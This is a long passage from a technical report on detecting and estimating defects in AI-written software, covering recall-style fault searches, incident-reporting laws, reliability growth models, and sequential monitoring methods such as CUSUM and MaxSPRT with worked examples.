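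*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with human-written ones submitted to a contest website before AI coding tools were common. It measured how much less often both programs in a pair fail on the same input than a single program fails. AI-written programs tended to fail together, but often less so than human-written ones. Pairs with one program of each kind usually did best. On one task, at the same level of individual reliability, a mixed pair failed 407 times less often than a single program, compared with 212 times for two human-written programs and 119 times for two AI-written ones.

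Shared faults are therefore not unique to AI, and people and models often make different mistakes. Both studies used small contest tasks with exact specifications, and Almeida and colleagues used only three tasks. Many of the models were small or are now old. The results don't show how often one model repeats a security flaw in real products, so an organization has to search its own code to find out.

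### Searching for the same fault, as in a recall

A device manufacturer can start a recall at any time, even without a statistical signal. If one device fails because of a bad component, the manufacturer uses the lot number to find others that may contain it. Similarly, an organization that has confirmed a fault in AI-written work can use the model version to find other work that may have the same fault.

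The comparison is limited because a model's output, unlike the devices in a lot, is not meant to be uniform. The same model version may omit a permission check in one program and include it in the next. Withdrawing everything the model wrote would remove much sound work, so the organization should instead search its output for the particular fault.

In the invoice example, the fault is that the code looks up a record by its number without checking who owns it. The firm could proceed as follows:

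1. Engineers describe the fault by its cause, since the same omission might expose an invoice in one place and let someone cancel another customer's order elsewhere.
2. They use the authorship records to list every change by that model version that is still in use, including code that someone has since moved or edited.
3. They write an automated check for the fault and run it first on the known case and on some code that is known to be sound.
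4. They run the check on the listed changes and have a person or another tool confirm each result.
5. They run the same check on human-written work and on work by other models.
6. They fix what they find, warn affected customers, tell the model's vendor, and record how many changes they searched, even if they found nothing.

The fifth step matters because different models and people can share a fault. It also provides the denominators that failure reports lack. Suppose the model version wrote 300 changes that look up customer records, and 12 of them lack the check. Among 300 comparable human-written changes, 6 lack it. The model's rate is twice the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 5.3, so the firm can't yet conclude that the model is worse. It has still found 18 latent defects that it can repair before anyone exploits them.

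A firm without authorship records can still run the check on all its code. That takes more work, and it would show how common the fault is but not which model tends to produce it.

### Which incident-reporting laws apply

Several recent laws require companies to report AI incidents or security problems. They differ in whether they would cover a failure in an ordinary product, such as an online shop, that runs on AI-written code but doesn't contain AI.

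| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Would it cover a failure in a product merely written with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | No, unless the product is itself a high-risk AI system |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Yes, if the failure is of one of these kinds |
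| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | Critical safety incidents, such as harm from a loss of control over a model | Almost never |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar critical safety incidents | Almost never |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the most relevant of the four. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. This would cover an attack through an authorization flaw, whether AI or a human wrote the code, but not a wrong shipping charge, which doesn't affect security. The act also leaves out many purely online services.

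The EU AI Act may provide another route for reporting failures. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which the act defines to include harm an AI system causes indirectly. A regulator might argue that this covers a coding model whose faulty output led to a death. But the provider would first have to learn of the failure and its model's part in it, which would usually depend on the customer's authorship records.

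California's law is aimed at much larger dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the harm must come from specific causes, such as a model helping someone make weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An outage from an ordinary coding mistake would not meet this definition, however expensive it was.

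Older rules for particular industries may apply more broadly. If faulty software in a medical device injures a patient, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA whether a person or an AI model wrote the code. But neither the FDA's rules nor the Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to state who wrote it, so nobody can sort the reports by author class unless the manufacturer adds that information.

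## Estimating how many defects are still hidden

A search like the one for missing ownership checks finds only the kind of defect that engineers already know about. To estimate how many defects of all kinds remain, engineers can use reliability growth models, which are curves that describe how quickly defects are found. Researchers proposed the first ones in the 1970s, and some firms have used them to judge whether software is ready to release.

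### What a falling discovery rate reveals

Suppose a team finds 40 defects in a program in its first month of use, 20 in the second and 10 in the third, and repairs each one. If the count keeps halving, the team will find 5 in the fourth month, 2 or 3 in the fifth, and about 10 in total after the third month, so the program began with about 80 defects. If the team had found 18 in the third month instead of 10, the monthly count would be falling much more slowly, and many more defects would probably remain.

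The Goel-Okumoto model, published in 1979, turns this reasoning into a formula. It assumes that all the defects are present at the start, that each hidden defect is equally likely to surface in a given month, and that engineers repair each one at once without adding others. Let *a* be the total number of defects and *m*(*t*) the number that people can expect to have found by time *t*. The number still hidden is *a* − *m*(*t*), and the discovery rate is proportional to it:

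d*m*/d*t* = *b*(*a* − *m*)

The hidden number therefore shrinks by the same proportion in every month. Nobody has found anything at time zero, so *m*(0) = 0, and the solution is

*a* − *m*(*t*) = *a*e<sup>−*bt*</sup>

or, rearranged,

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e<sup>−*bt*</sup>)

Here *a* is the number of defects that people would eventually find if they kept using the software in the same way, and *b* is the discovery rate for each hidden defect. If *b* is 0.20 a month, a hidden defect has an 18% chance of surfacing in the next month and takes an average of five months (1/*b*) to surface. Actual counts vary around the curve by chance.

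### Two groups of code with different discovery rates

In the earlier examples, the invented firm's 50 failures from a month's changes arrived evenly over a year. Suppose instead that the defects behind them surface along Goel-Okumoto curves, and that some take longer than a year. The 1,000 human-written changes contain 20 defects, with *b* = 0.20 a month. The 1,000 AI-written changes contain 30, with *b* = 0.08, so these take 12.5 months on average to surface. After three months, the firm can expect to have found

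20 × (1 − e<sup>−0.6</sup>) = 9.0 in human-written changes

30 × (1 − e<sup>−0.24</sup>) = 6.4 in AI-written changes

| Months in use | Found, human-written | Found, AI-written | Hidden, human-written | Hidden, AI-written | Apparent rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 23.6 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 18.6 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 11.5 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 19.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.29 |
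| 36 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.42 |

The AI-written changes look better for most of the first year, and the totals become equal only near month 12. At three months, a manager would conclude that AI-written work fails 29% less often, although it has more than twice as many hidden defects. Both groups are the same age, so comparing new code only with new code would not prevent this mistake.

The monthly counts cross sooner, after a little over four months. At first, human-written changes produce about 4 new defects a month and AI-written changes 2.4, but the human rate falls faster. The firm would struggle to predict this from the first three months, when the expected counts for AI-written changes are 2.3, 2.1 and 2.0, because random variation would easily hide so small a decline.

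These values of *b* are invented. If defects in AI-written code surfaced sooner than those in human-written code, early counts would exaggerate the difference instead.

### Other curves through the same data

The delayed S-shaped model allows for a slow start:

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − (1 + *bt*)e<sup>−*bt*</sup>)

Discovery speeds up until time 1/*b* and then gradually slows. The slow start can come from late reporting or from one fault masking another, according to *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (Pritchard, Mitra and Nagaraju, 2024). Discovery can also start slowly in new software because few customers have installed it.

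The Musa-Okumoto model assumes that early repairs help more than later ones, since people tend to run into the most easily triggered defects first:

*m*(*t*) = (1/*θ*) ln(1 + *λ*<sub>0</sub>*θt*)

Here *λ*<sub>0</sub> is the failure rate at the start, and *θ* controls how much each repair lowers it. The curve slows down but never levels off, so it can be used to estimate how many defects will surface by a given date, but not the total. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, points out that assuming an endless supply of defects may be close enough to the truth, because developers rewrite code before anyone finds all its defects.

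Wood compared nine models at Tandem Computers, whose customers needed systems that ran without interruption. In the first of four releases, testers found 100 defects over 20 weeks, a figure Wood scaled to protect company secrets. Another 34 surfaced in the first year after release. The table shows what four of the models predicted from the 20 weeks of testing.

| Model | Predicted total | Still hidden at release |
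|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 102 | 2 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 133 | 33 |
| Musa-Okumoto, up to a cutoff date | 160 | 60 |
| Pareto, in which defects have different discovery rates | 462 | 362 |
| Actual, after one year | 134 | 34 |

The Goel-Okumoto model's estimate was almost exactly right here. But a firm has to choose a model before it knows how many defects are hidden, and the choice changed the estimate from 2 to 362.

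### Fitting a curve and judging its uncertainty

To fit a curve, an analyst finds the values of *a* and *b* that bring it closest to the defect counts so far. Two common methods are least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the counts, and maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed counts most probable.

Early data can't separate the two parameters well. At the start, the discovery rate is *a* × *b*, or 30 × 0.08 = 2.4 a month for the AI-written changes. A group with 60 defects and a *b* of 0.04 would start at the same rate. After three months, the expected numbers of defects found would be 6.4 and 6.8, so the firm could not tell whether the group had started with 30 defects or 60.

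Tandem had this trouble with its fourth release, in which testers found 42 defects. Wood's preferred form of least squares gave an estimated total of 52. Maximum likelihood gave 62, with a 90% interval of 51 to 106, so between 9 and 64 defects could still have been hidden. Nine surfaced in the first year. The estimate from another form of least squares jumped from 66 to 325 in a single week. In Wood's experience, estimates don't settle down until about 60% of the way through testing.

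The estimate also depends on how testing time is measured. When Wood used calendar time for this release, the predicted total was 457 in week 15 and 85 in week 19. When he used hours of processor time, it was 48 in week 15 and 52 in week 19. Calendar time kept running when testing slowed or stopped, which distorted the curve.

Goel-Okumoto also predicted 23 hidden defects for the third release, and customers and staff found 20. For the second release it predicted 64, and they found only 8. Very few customers used that release, so many of its defects may have had no chance to cause a failure. Wood got a better result, 33 predicted and 28 found, by combining the second and third releases in a two-stage model. But he adjusted the data or the model for each release, and concluded that no single method seemed to work for all of them.

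### What continuous release does to the assumptions

Tandem tested each release for months before shipping it. Many firms now change their software every day, which undermines the models in several ways.

Repairs can add defects. Wood notes that tests are less likely to catch these, because engineers usually retest repaired code less thoroughly than they tested the original. Engineers are also making more repairs. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that an AI model had found.

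Usage can also change, which changes *b*. No curve based on the quiet months after Microsoft's July fix would have predicted the November outage. The models could not estimate defects that someone deliberately placed to stay dormant until a chosen date or command, because those defects cause no early failures from which to extrapolate.

New code is the most basic problem, because the total *a* is no longer fixed. In *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, Yim (2025) fitted 56 standard distributions to the way production outages accumulated at machine learning services that billions of devices use. The exponential distribution, which gives the Goel-Okumoto curve its shape, was not among the ten best fits. A uniform distribution, which means a constant rate, came third. We would expect a constant rate if new defects arrive about as fast as engineers remove old ones, although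 some outages had operational causes instead of code defects.

### Following each month's changes as a cohort

The firm can get close to a fixed total by treating each month's changes as a separate cohort and counting each cohort's defects by age. The table shows the expected number of new defects in four monthly cohorts of AI-written changes, with the same values as before (*a* = 30, *b* = 0.08), assuming the firm merges each cohort at the start of its month.

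| Merged in | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| April | – | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| July | – | – | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| October | – | – | – | 6.4 |
| All four | 6.4 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 18.5 |

Each cohort has the same number of defects and improves with age, so the near tripling of the bottom row over the year doesn't show a decline in quality. A growth curve fitted to a single cohort could work, but one fitted to the bottom row would be meaningless.

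The firm can also use older cohorts to estimate the total number of defects in a new one. If 21.3% of defects in the older cohorts' AI-written changes surfaced within three months, and a new cohort has had six by then, the estimated total is 6 / 0.213, or about 28. With only six defects, the 95% interval from chance alone is about 10 to 61. Combining a year of cohorts, with 77 defects found by the same age, would narrow the interval to 24 to 38 per cohort.

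This estimate works only if the new cohort resembles the old ones. The firm may have to watch a cohort for two or three years to learn what share of defects surfaces early, and by then it will probably be using a different AI model. It also has to assign each defect to the right cohort. SZZ tends to trace defects to changes that are too recent, which makes them appear to surface sooner than they did and leads the firm to underestimate how many are still hidden. Developers also delete or rewrite some of the changes in a cohort, which survival analysis can account for by treating those changes as censored.

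Age is important in real projects as well. In the Shape of Code blog post *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), two AI agents looked for patterns in where developers had fixed defects in open-source projects. Both pointed out that the data lacked each file's age, which was likely to be an important factor.

In an earlier post, Shape of Code followed 53 Linux kernel releases as cohorts, using developers' records of which commit introduced each defect. On average, 42% of the fixes made after release came within the first 200 days, so a firm that stopped watching then would have missed the other 58%. After that point, the total number of fixes grew roughly with the cube root of time. This growth keeps slowing but has no ceiling, so the curve is closer to Musa-Okumoto than to Goel-Okumoto and can't be used to estimate *a*.

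### The National Academies' judgment and later tests

The US National Research Council's 2015 report on defense systems, *Reliability Growth*, concluded that these models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. Its main reason was that repairs sometimes introduce defects, so reliability doesn't improve steadily. It added that software's reliability can vary with how people use it, and that developers who work until every automated test passes may leave no failures to analyze. The council saw more promise in models that use features of the code and its history, such as how much developers have recently changed it. These can show which parts of a program are likely to have defects.

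Later research gives little reason to overturn that judgment. Pritchard and colleagues fitted three standard models to the early part of two old datasets and predicted the rest. The exponential Goel-Okumoto model did best on the dataset with an S-shaped pattern, where its squared error was less than a third of the delayed S-shaped model's. It did worse than a more flexible model on the other dataset, where discovery was roughly exponential. So even a curve that seems to have the right shape may not give the best forecast.

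In *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) ran a larger test on 60 real datasets. They used traditional growth curves to generate artificial defect histories, then trained a neural network on the ones that most resembled the target project. Its predictions were up to 23.3% more accurate than those of the traditional models. But many public datasets are small or decades old, and they seldom show how many defects remained when data collection ended, so such tests can check forecasts of the next discoveries but not estimates of how many defects are still hidden.

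Shape of Code reviewed the research in February 2025 and found no model good enough to estimate the reliability of a software system. In April 2026 it tried estimating the total number of defects from how often users report defects that others have already reported. In theory, repeat reports should become more common as fewer unknown defects remain, but the calculation showed that random variation would hide this pattern.

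### When AI tools speed up discovery

A better way of looking for defects raises *b*. Discoveries then jump even if nobody has introduced more defects than before.

Suppose that after 12 months the invented firm starts scanning all its code with an AI tool, which raises *b* to 1.0 a month for both groups. In the following month, the firm finds 8.4 defects from the original month's changes, seven times the 1.2 it would expect to find without the tool. An analyst who fitted a growth curve to the monthly counts would infer a sudden drop in quality, although the software has fewer hidden defects than ever.

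Scanning both groups also moves the apparent rate ratio from 1.02 to 1.33, closer to the true 1.5, because it reveals defects that were slow to surface. But if the firm distrusts AI-written code and scans only that, it will overestimate the ratio. If it scanned only the AI-written changes, between months 3 and 4, the total defects found in them would rise to 21.3, against 11.0 in the human-written ones, a ratio of 1.94.

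Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a jump of this kind. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 for a single release. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111, about two thirds of them with AI models. Two of the bugs Mozilla described were 15 and 20 years old, much older than AI coding tools. Mozilla did not think it had found every security bug.

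Public counts of vulnerabilities rose in the same period. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites one count of 97,664 published in 2026 by November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searches. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports, from Google's figures, that the monthly number rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. FIRST, an association of security response teams, had predicted 66,000 for the whole year. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* reports that the count passed that number in September.

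These totals don't show how much of the rise comes from better searching and how much from new code, including AI-written code. Trends in actual attacks don't show this either. The number of published vulnerabilities was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited was only 10% higher, according to VulnCheck figures reported by The Next Web. But Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, more than the 127 it counted in all of 2025. Attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws, so neither figure measures how many defects exist.

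Publication practices also affect the counts. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing by mid-2026, but only 126 had become published CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. For one Firefox release, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs under three CVE numbers.

A firm can limit the confusion by recording how each defect was found and fitting the growth curve only to failures in use. When a scan finds a defect first, the analyst should treat it as censored on the day it is repaired, since it can no longer cause a failure.

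Engineers can also use scans to estimate how many defects are hidden, through a method called fault seeding. They plant known defects in a test copy of the software and count how many the scan finds. If it finds 15 of 20 planted defects and 30 real ones, its catch rate is 75%, which suggests 40 real defects in all and 10 still hidden. The National Research Council warns that seeding can give biased results. Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones, and one defect can stop a program before it reaches another.

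### The closest work on AI-written code

No published study appears to fit a reliability growth model to AI-written code in use. Researchers have instead measured the reliability of finished programs. Shafique (*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, 2026) had AI agents write versions of ten standard Linux utilities, then fed random input to these and to the human-written originals. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, for instance in an endless loop. These results give failure counts under artificial conditions, but not *a* or *b* for customers' use.

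A June 2026 analysis by Shape of Code comes closest to testing the models' assumptions. It used programs that coding agents had written to a single specification and ran each on a million random inputs. If a program's chance of error is the same for every input, the gaps between wrong answers should follow an exponential distribution, which Goel-Okumoto also assumes for the time a defect takes to surface. In the program examined most closely, the gaps were close to exponential, but a mixture of two rates described them better, with an average gap of 482 inputs for a tenth of the data and 2,735 for the rest. The programs were only about 500 lines long and did one job, and Shape of Code expects larger ones to need much more complicated models.

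## Detecting a rise in failures, with and without authorship records

Before the invented firm had AI tools, it merged 2,000 changes a month, and 40 of them (2%) caused a failure within a year of merging. If that number rises after the firm adopts AI, the firm has a reason to investigate, even if nobody recorded who wrote which change. With authorship records, it can also compare AI-written changes with human-written ones. Either way, it has to distinguish a real rise from chance variation early enough to be useful.

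### The cumulative sum chart

Suppose AI starts writing half the changes in May, which raises the expected number of failures from each monthly cohort from 40 to 50. One month's count can't show this reliably, because chance alone moves the count between about 28 and 52 in 19 months out of 20. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up small excesses from one month to the next. The firm could use this rule:

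new sum = max(0, old sum + failures − 45)

It subtracts 45 because that is halfway between the usual 40 failures and the 50 it is meant to detect. A sum of 15 or more counts as a signal. The table shows the chart for seven cohorts, each with its full year of failures.

| Merged in | Failures | Failures − 45 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 43 | −2 | 0 |
| February | 37 | −8 | 0 |
| March | 48 | 3 | 3 |
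| April | 41 | −4 | 0 |
| May | 52 | 7 | 7 |
| June | 47 | 2 | 9 |
| July | 51 | 6 | 15 (signal) |

No single month here is remarkable, but three fairly high counts in a row are enough for a signal. The sum never goes below zero, so that a deterioration shows up quickly even after a series of good results, as *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, explains. Without that floor, the sum would have been −11 after the first four months and only 4 by July.

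Hospitals often update the chart after every patient instead of every month. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) gives the scores for this version. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the usual failure rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> the lowest rate that would be unacceptable. A failure adds ln(*p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub>) to the sum, and a success adds ln[(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)], which is negative. With rates of 2% and 2.5%, each failed change adds 0.223 and each sound one subtracts 0.005. Hospitals can also give each patient an expected risk, so that a surgeon doesn't trigger an alarm just by taking difficult cases. A firm could do the same for changes to risky parts of its software.

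### False alarms and detection delay

A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise. With a limit of 15, the firm's chart would give a false alarm about once every 12 years on average, and would take three or four cohorts to detect a rise from 40 failures to 50. A limit of 20 would reduce false alarms to about one every 40 years, but detecting the same rise would take roughly one more cohort.

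These averages can be misleading because the time to a false alarm varies widely. Even with an average of 12 years, the chart has about a 7% chance of a false alarm in its first year. Hubig and colleagues therefore prefer to choose the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period, then find the limit by simulation. The firm would generate many artificial series at its usual 2% rate, record the highest sum in each, and set the limit at a value that only 5% of the series exceed.

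A chart designed for a large rise is slow to detect a small one. If AI wrote 10% of the changes, the expected count would be 42, and the firm's chart would take more than three years of cohorts to signal. Charts are also slow when there are few cases to count. In Hubig and colleagues' simulations, most charts for small hospitals, with about seven relevant patients a year, did not detect a real deterioration within the year.

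### Tests that allow repeated looks

An analyst who tests each new monthly cohort separately at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the failure rate hasn't changed. For this reason, *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) advises against monitoring hospitals with repeated one-off comparisons.

Sequential tests allow for the repeated looks in advance. Vaccine and drug safety researchers often use the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each look, the analyst compares the number of events since monitoring began, *c*, with the number expected at the usual rate, *μ*. If *c* is larger, the analyst calculates the log likelihood ratio:

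*LLR* = *c* ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

This ratio measures how much better the data fit the observed rate than the usual rate. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, the analyst calculates a critical value before monitoring starts, using the planned number of looks at the data and the amount of data expected at each. A signal occurs the first time the ratio exceeds that value. Silva and Kulldorff describe free software for this calculation in *CV.Poisson*.

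Suppose the firm's first four cohorts after adopting AI have 200 failures instead of the expected 160. Then

200 × ln(200/160) − 40 = 4.6

The data are about 100 times as probable at the higher failure rate as at the usual one, so the natural log of the likelihood ratio is about 4.6. A single test at the 5% level requires about 1.4. Testing monthly for a year raises that threshold to at most about 3.5, so this result is a signal of a rise in failures.

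Unlike a basic CUSUM, MaxSPRT doesn't require the analyst to guess the size of the rise. But it counts everything since the start date, so several months with few failures can hide a later rise. It suits cases where the rise would begin at a known time, such as the day the firm introduced a new coding model, while a CUSUM suits a rise that could begin at any time.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test of MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million insured people. MaxSPRT detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls.

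### Estimating when the rate changed

After a signal on a CUSUM chart, the firm can get a rough estimate of when the rise began from the last month the chart was at zero. In the example that was April, so the rise seems to have started with the May cohort.

Change-point methods do this more carefully. The analyst splits the series at every possible month, fits one failure rate before the split and another after it, and picks the split that makes the counts most probable. For the seven cohorts, the best split is after April, with averages of 42 before and 50 after. A split after February, with averages of 40 and 48, fits almost as well. With so few months, the firm can't tell whether the rise began when AI arrived in May or two months earlier. Even a precise date wouldn't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in the same month, such as a reorganization or a new testing system.

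### Failures that have not happened or reached the records yet

The July count isn't complete until the following July, so the signal arrives about 15 months after AI began writing half the changes, even though detecting it takes only three cohorts.

Gomon and colleagues point out that waiting for a fixed follow-up period delays detection, and describe charts that use every failure as soon as it happens. The analyst calculates how many failures to expect by today from the age of each change in use, then compares that number with the failures so far. For a rate *r* times the usual one, the chart shows the largest value, over all possible starting dates, of

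*N* ln *r* − (*r* − 1)*Λ*

where *N* is the number of failures since that date and *Λ* the number expected. The user has to choose *r* in advance. Gomon (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, developed a version that estimates it from the data.

If failures arrive evenly over the year, a single test of this kind on the cohorts merged since May would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise after about eight months. But the test works only if the firm knows how quickly failures normally appear and AI-written work follows the same timing. If defects in AI-written changes surface more slowly, at the discovery rates in the earlier growth-curve example, a new cohort would produce 15 failures in its first three months, when the firm would expect 18. The chart would then show an apparent improvement even though quality had declined.

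Late reporting also makes recent months look better than they were. Suppose engineers record and trace 60% of failures in the month they happen, 85% by the end of the next month and all of them a month later. If they have traced 27 failures from the latest month so far, the firm should estimate that 27 / 0.6, or 45, happened. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 30 to 65, because the estimate extrapolates from few reports. Hubig and colleagues report that in Bavaria's regular hospital monitoring, up to a year and a half could pass between an event and any intervention.

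Revised data also cause trouble for sequential tests, because most of them assume that data from earlier looks stay fixed (*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*). A firm breaks this assumption whenever it adds a late report, or traces a failure to a different change and moves the failure to another cohort. A simple precaution is to test only months whose counts have settled, though this adds to the delay.

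### How a US registry monitored the Mynx device

The Mynx is one of several devices for closing the small hole doctors make in an artery in the groin to reach the heart. Researchers already suspected that it caused more complications than others, but the FDA's usual system relies on people to report individual cases. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, instead used CathPCI, a national registry of heart procedures that records which device each patient received and what happened before discharge.

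Doctors may choose the Mynx for different kinds of patients, which could have made a simple comparison unfair, so the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated each patient's probability of getting a Mynx, then paired each Mynx patient with someone who had nearly the same probability but got another device. *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification in the CathPCI* (Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study, lists 15 variables used to estimate that probability, including age, sex, diabetes and whether the procedure was an emergency. Paired patients also had to have had their procedures within six months of each other, which limits distortion from trends over time.

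Each time new data arrived, every three months, software called DELTA matched the patients again and calculated the difference between the two complication rates, with a confidence interval. It gave an alert if the whole interval was above or below zero. To allow for repeated analyses, the researchers widened the intervals by the O'Brien-Fleming method, which requires the strongest evidence in the earliest analyses.

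The first alert came after three quarterly uploads, or nine months of data, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Automation speeds clinical safety surveillance study* (2017). It persisted until the study ended. Of the 73,124 patients who received a Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013, 1.2% had a vascular complication, such as bleeding at the puncture site, compared with 0.8% of the matched patients. The relative risk was 1.59 (95% interval 1.42 to 1.78). Resnic and colleagues confirmed the alerts in a separate sample of 48,992 patients from 2014 and 2015.

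Matching can only account for what the registry records. The registry had no data, for example, on exactly where doctors had punctured the artery. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017) summarizes an editorial suggesting that doctors might have chosen the Mynx for arteries that were harder to close, and that they needed time to learn to use it. The device stayed on the market. Majithia and colleagues recommend deciding before monitoring begins what level of risk will prompt action, because nobody has fully established what should follow an alert.

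To test whether the alert could have come sooner, they also added patients from July 2009 onward. The alert then came in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than in the original study. In the year between the two alert dates, 24,949 patients received a Mynx. A firm avoids this kind of delay if it starts monitoring on the day it adopts a coding tool.

Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall at that point might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications. This seems to count every complication in the roughly 80,000 patients who later received a Mynx. Most of them would presumably have received another device instead. The complication rate was 0.73% with other devices and 1.20% with the Mynx, so the number avoided would be closer to 400.

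The Mynx study had two advantages that most software firms lack. The registry always recorded which device a patient received, and complications appeared before discharge, so the researchers didn't have to wait a year for each quarter's results.

### How long the firm would have to wait

Without authorship records, the invented firm can compare its overall failure rate with the known past rate of 2%. With complete records, it can compare AI-written changes with human-written ones. To see which comparison detects a rise sooner, we assume as before that AI-written changes fail 3% of the time and human-written ones 2%. The firm tests only for a rise, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

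If AI writes 10% of the changes, a cohort has 42 failures on average instead of 40. Chance moves a monthly count by about its square root, so the number of cohorts the firm needs is

[(1.645 × √40 + 0.842 × √42) / (42 − 40)]² = 63

The 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The firm would have to merge changes for 63 months and then watch the last cohort for another year, so an answer would take 75 months. By then, it would mostly concern coding models that the firm no longer uses.

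With complete labels, the firm compares 200 AI-written changes a month with 1,800 human-written ones. If both groups really failed at the same overall rate of 2.1%, chance would typically move the monthly difference between their observed rates by

√(0.021/200 + 0.021/1,800) = 0.0108, or 1.08 percentage points

With true rates of 3% and 2%, the corresponding figure is 1.27 points. The difference to detect is one point, so the firm needs

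[(1.645 × 1.08 + 0.842 × 1.27) / 1]² = 8 cohorts

This takes 20 months, including the year of follow-up. The table shows the results for other shares of AI-written work, not counting the 12 months of follow-up. The last column shows the results if a random 40% of AI-written changes are recorded as human-written.

| AI's share of changes | Expected failures per cohort | Total against a known 2% | Total, allowing for 5% drift | Complete labels | Labels that miss 40% |
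|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 63 | Never | 8 | 14 |
| 30% | 46 | 7 | 17 | 3–4 | 7 |
| 50% | 50 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 90% | 58 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 76 |

Authorship labels save years when AI writes a tenth of the changes, but almost no time when it writes half. At half, both methods need about 15 months because most of the wait is the year of follow-up. The figures in the table are for one test at the end. Testing every month would require somewhat more data, though a large difference could show up earlier.

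A firm without labels can detect a rise sooner if AI use is concentrated. Suppose all 200 AI-written changes come from one team that merges 400 changes a month. That team's expected failures rise from 8 to 10, and it would take about 13 cohorts from the team to detect this, instead of 63 from the whole firm. The firm would need to know the team's past failure rate.

### When the past rate drifts

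The comparison with the past assumes that human-written changes would still fail 2% of the time. Suppose the rate has drifted up by 5%, to 2.1%, because customers use the software more heavily or new scanning tools reveal old flaws. The firm would expect 42 failures per cohort even if AI-written work were no worse than human-written work. It would expect the same number without drift if AI wrote 10% of the changes and they failed 1.5 times as often as human-written ones. More data can't separate the two explanations. The test on 63 cohorts would give a signal 80% of the time even if AI contributed nothing to the rise. If the rate had instead drifted down by 5%, to 1.9%, the drift would cancel the effect of AI almost exactly.

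To guard against this, the firm could raise an alarm only when failures clearly exceed 42 per cohort. This makes detection slower, as the fourth column of the table shows. With 30% AI-written work, the firm needs 17 cohorts instead of 7, and with 10% it can never detect the effect. Drift distorts the comparison by label much less. If it affects both kinds of work equally, the rate ratio stays at 1.5.

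A drift of 5% is small compared with the uncertainty in the past rate. Even without any drift, a rate based on one year of changes, with 480 failures, has a 95% interval of about 9% either way. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) describes a version of MaxSPRT for cases in which the expected count is uncertain. It allows for chance variation in the past data, but no test can correct for a trend that the analyst doesn't know about.

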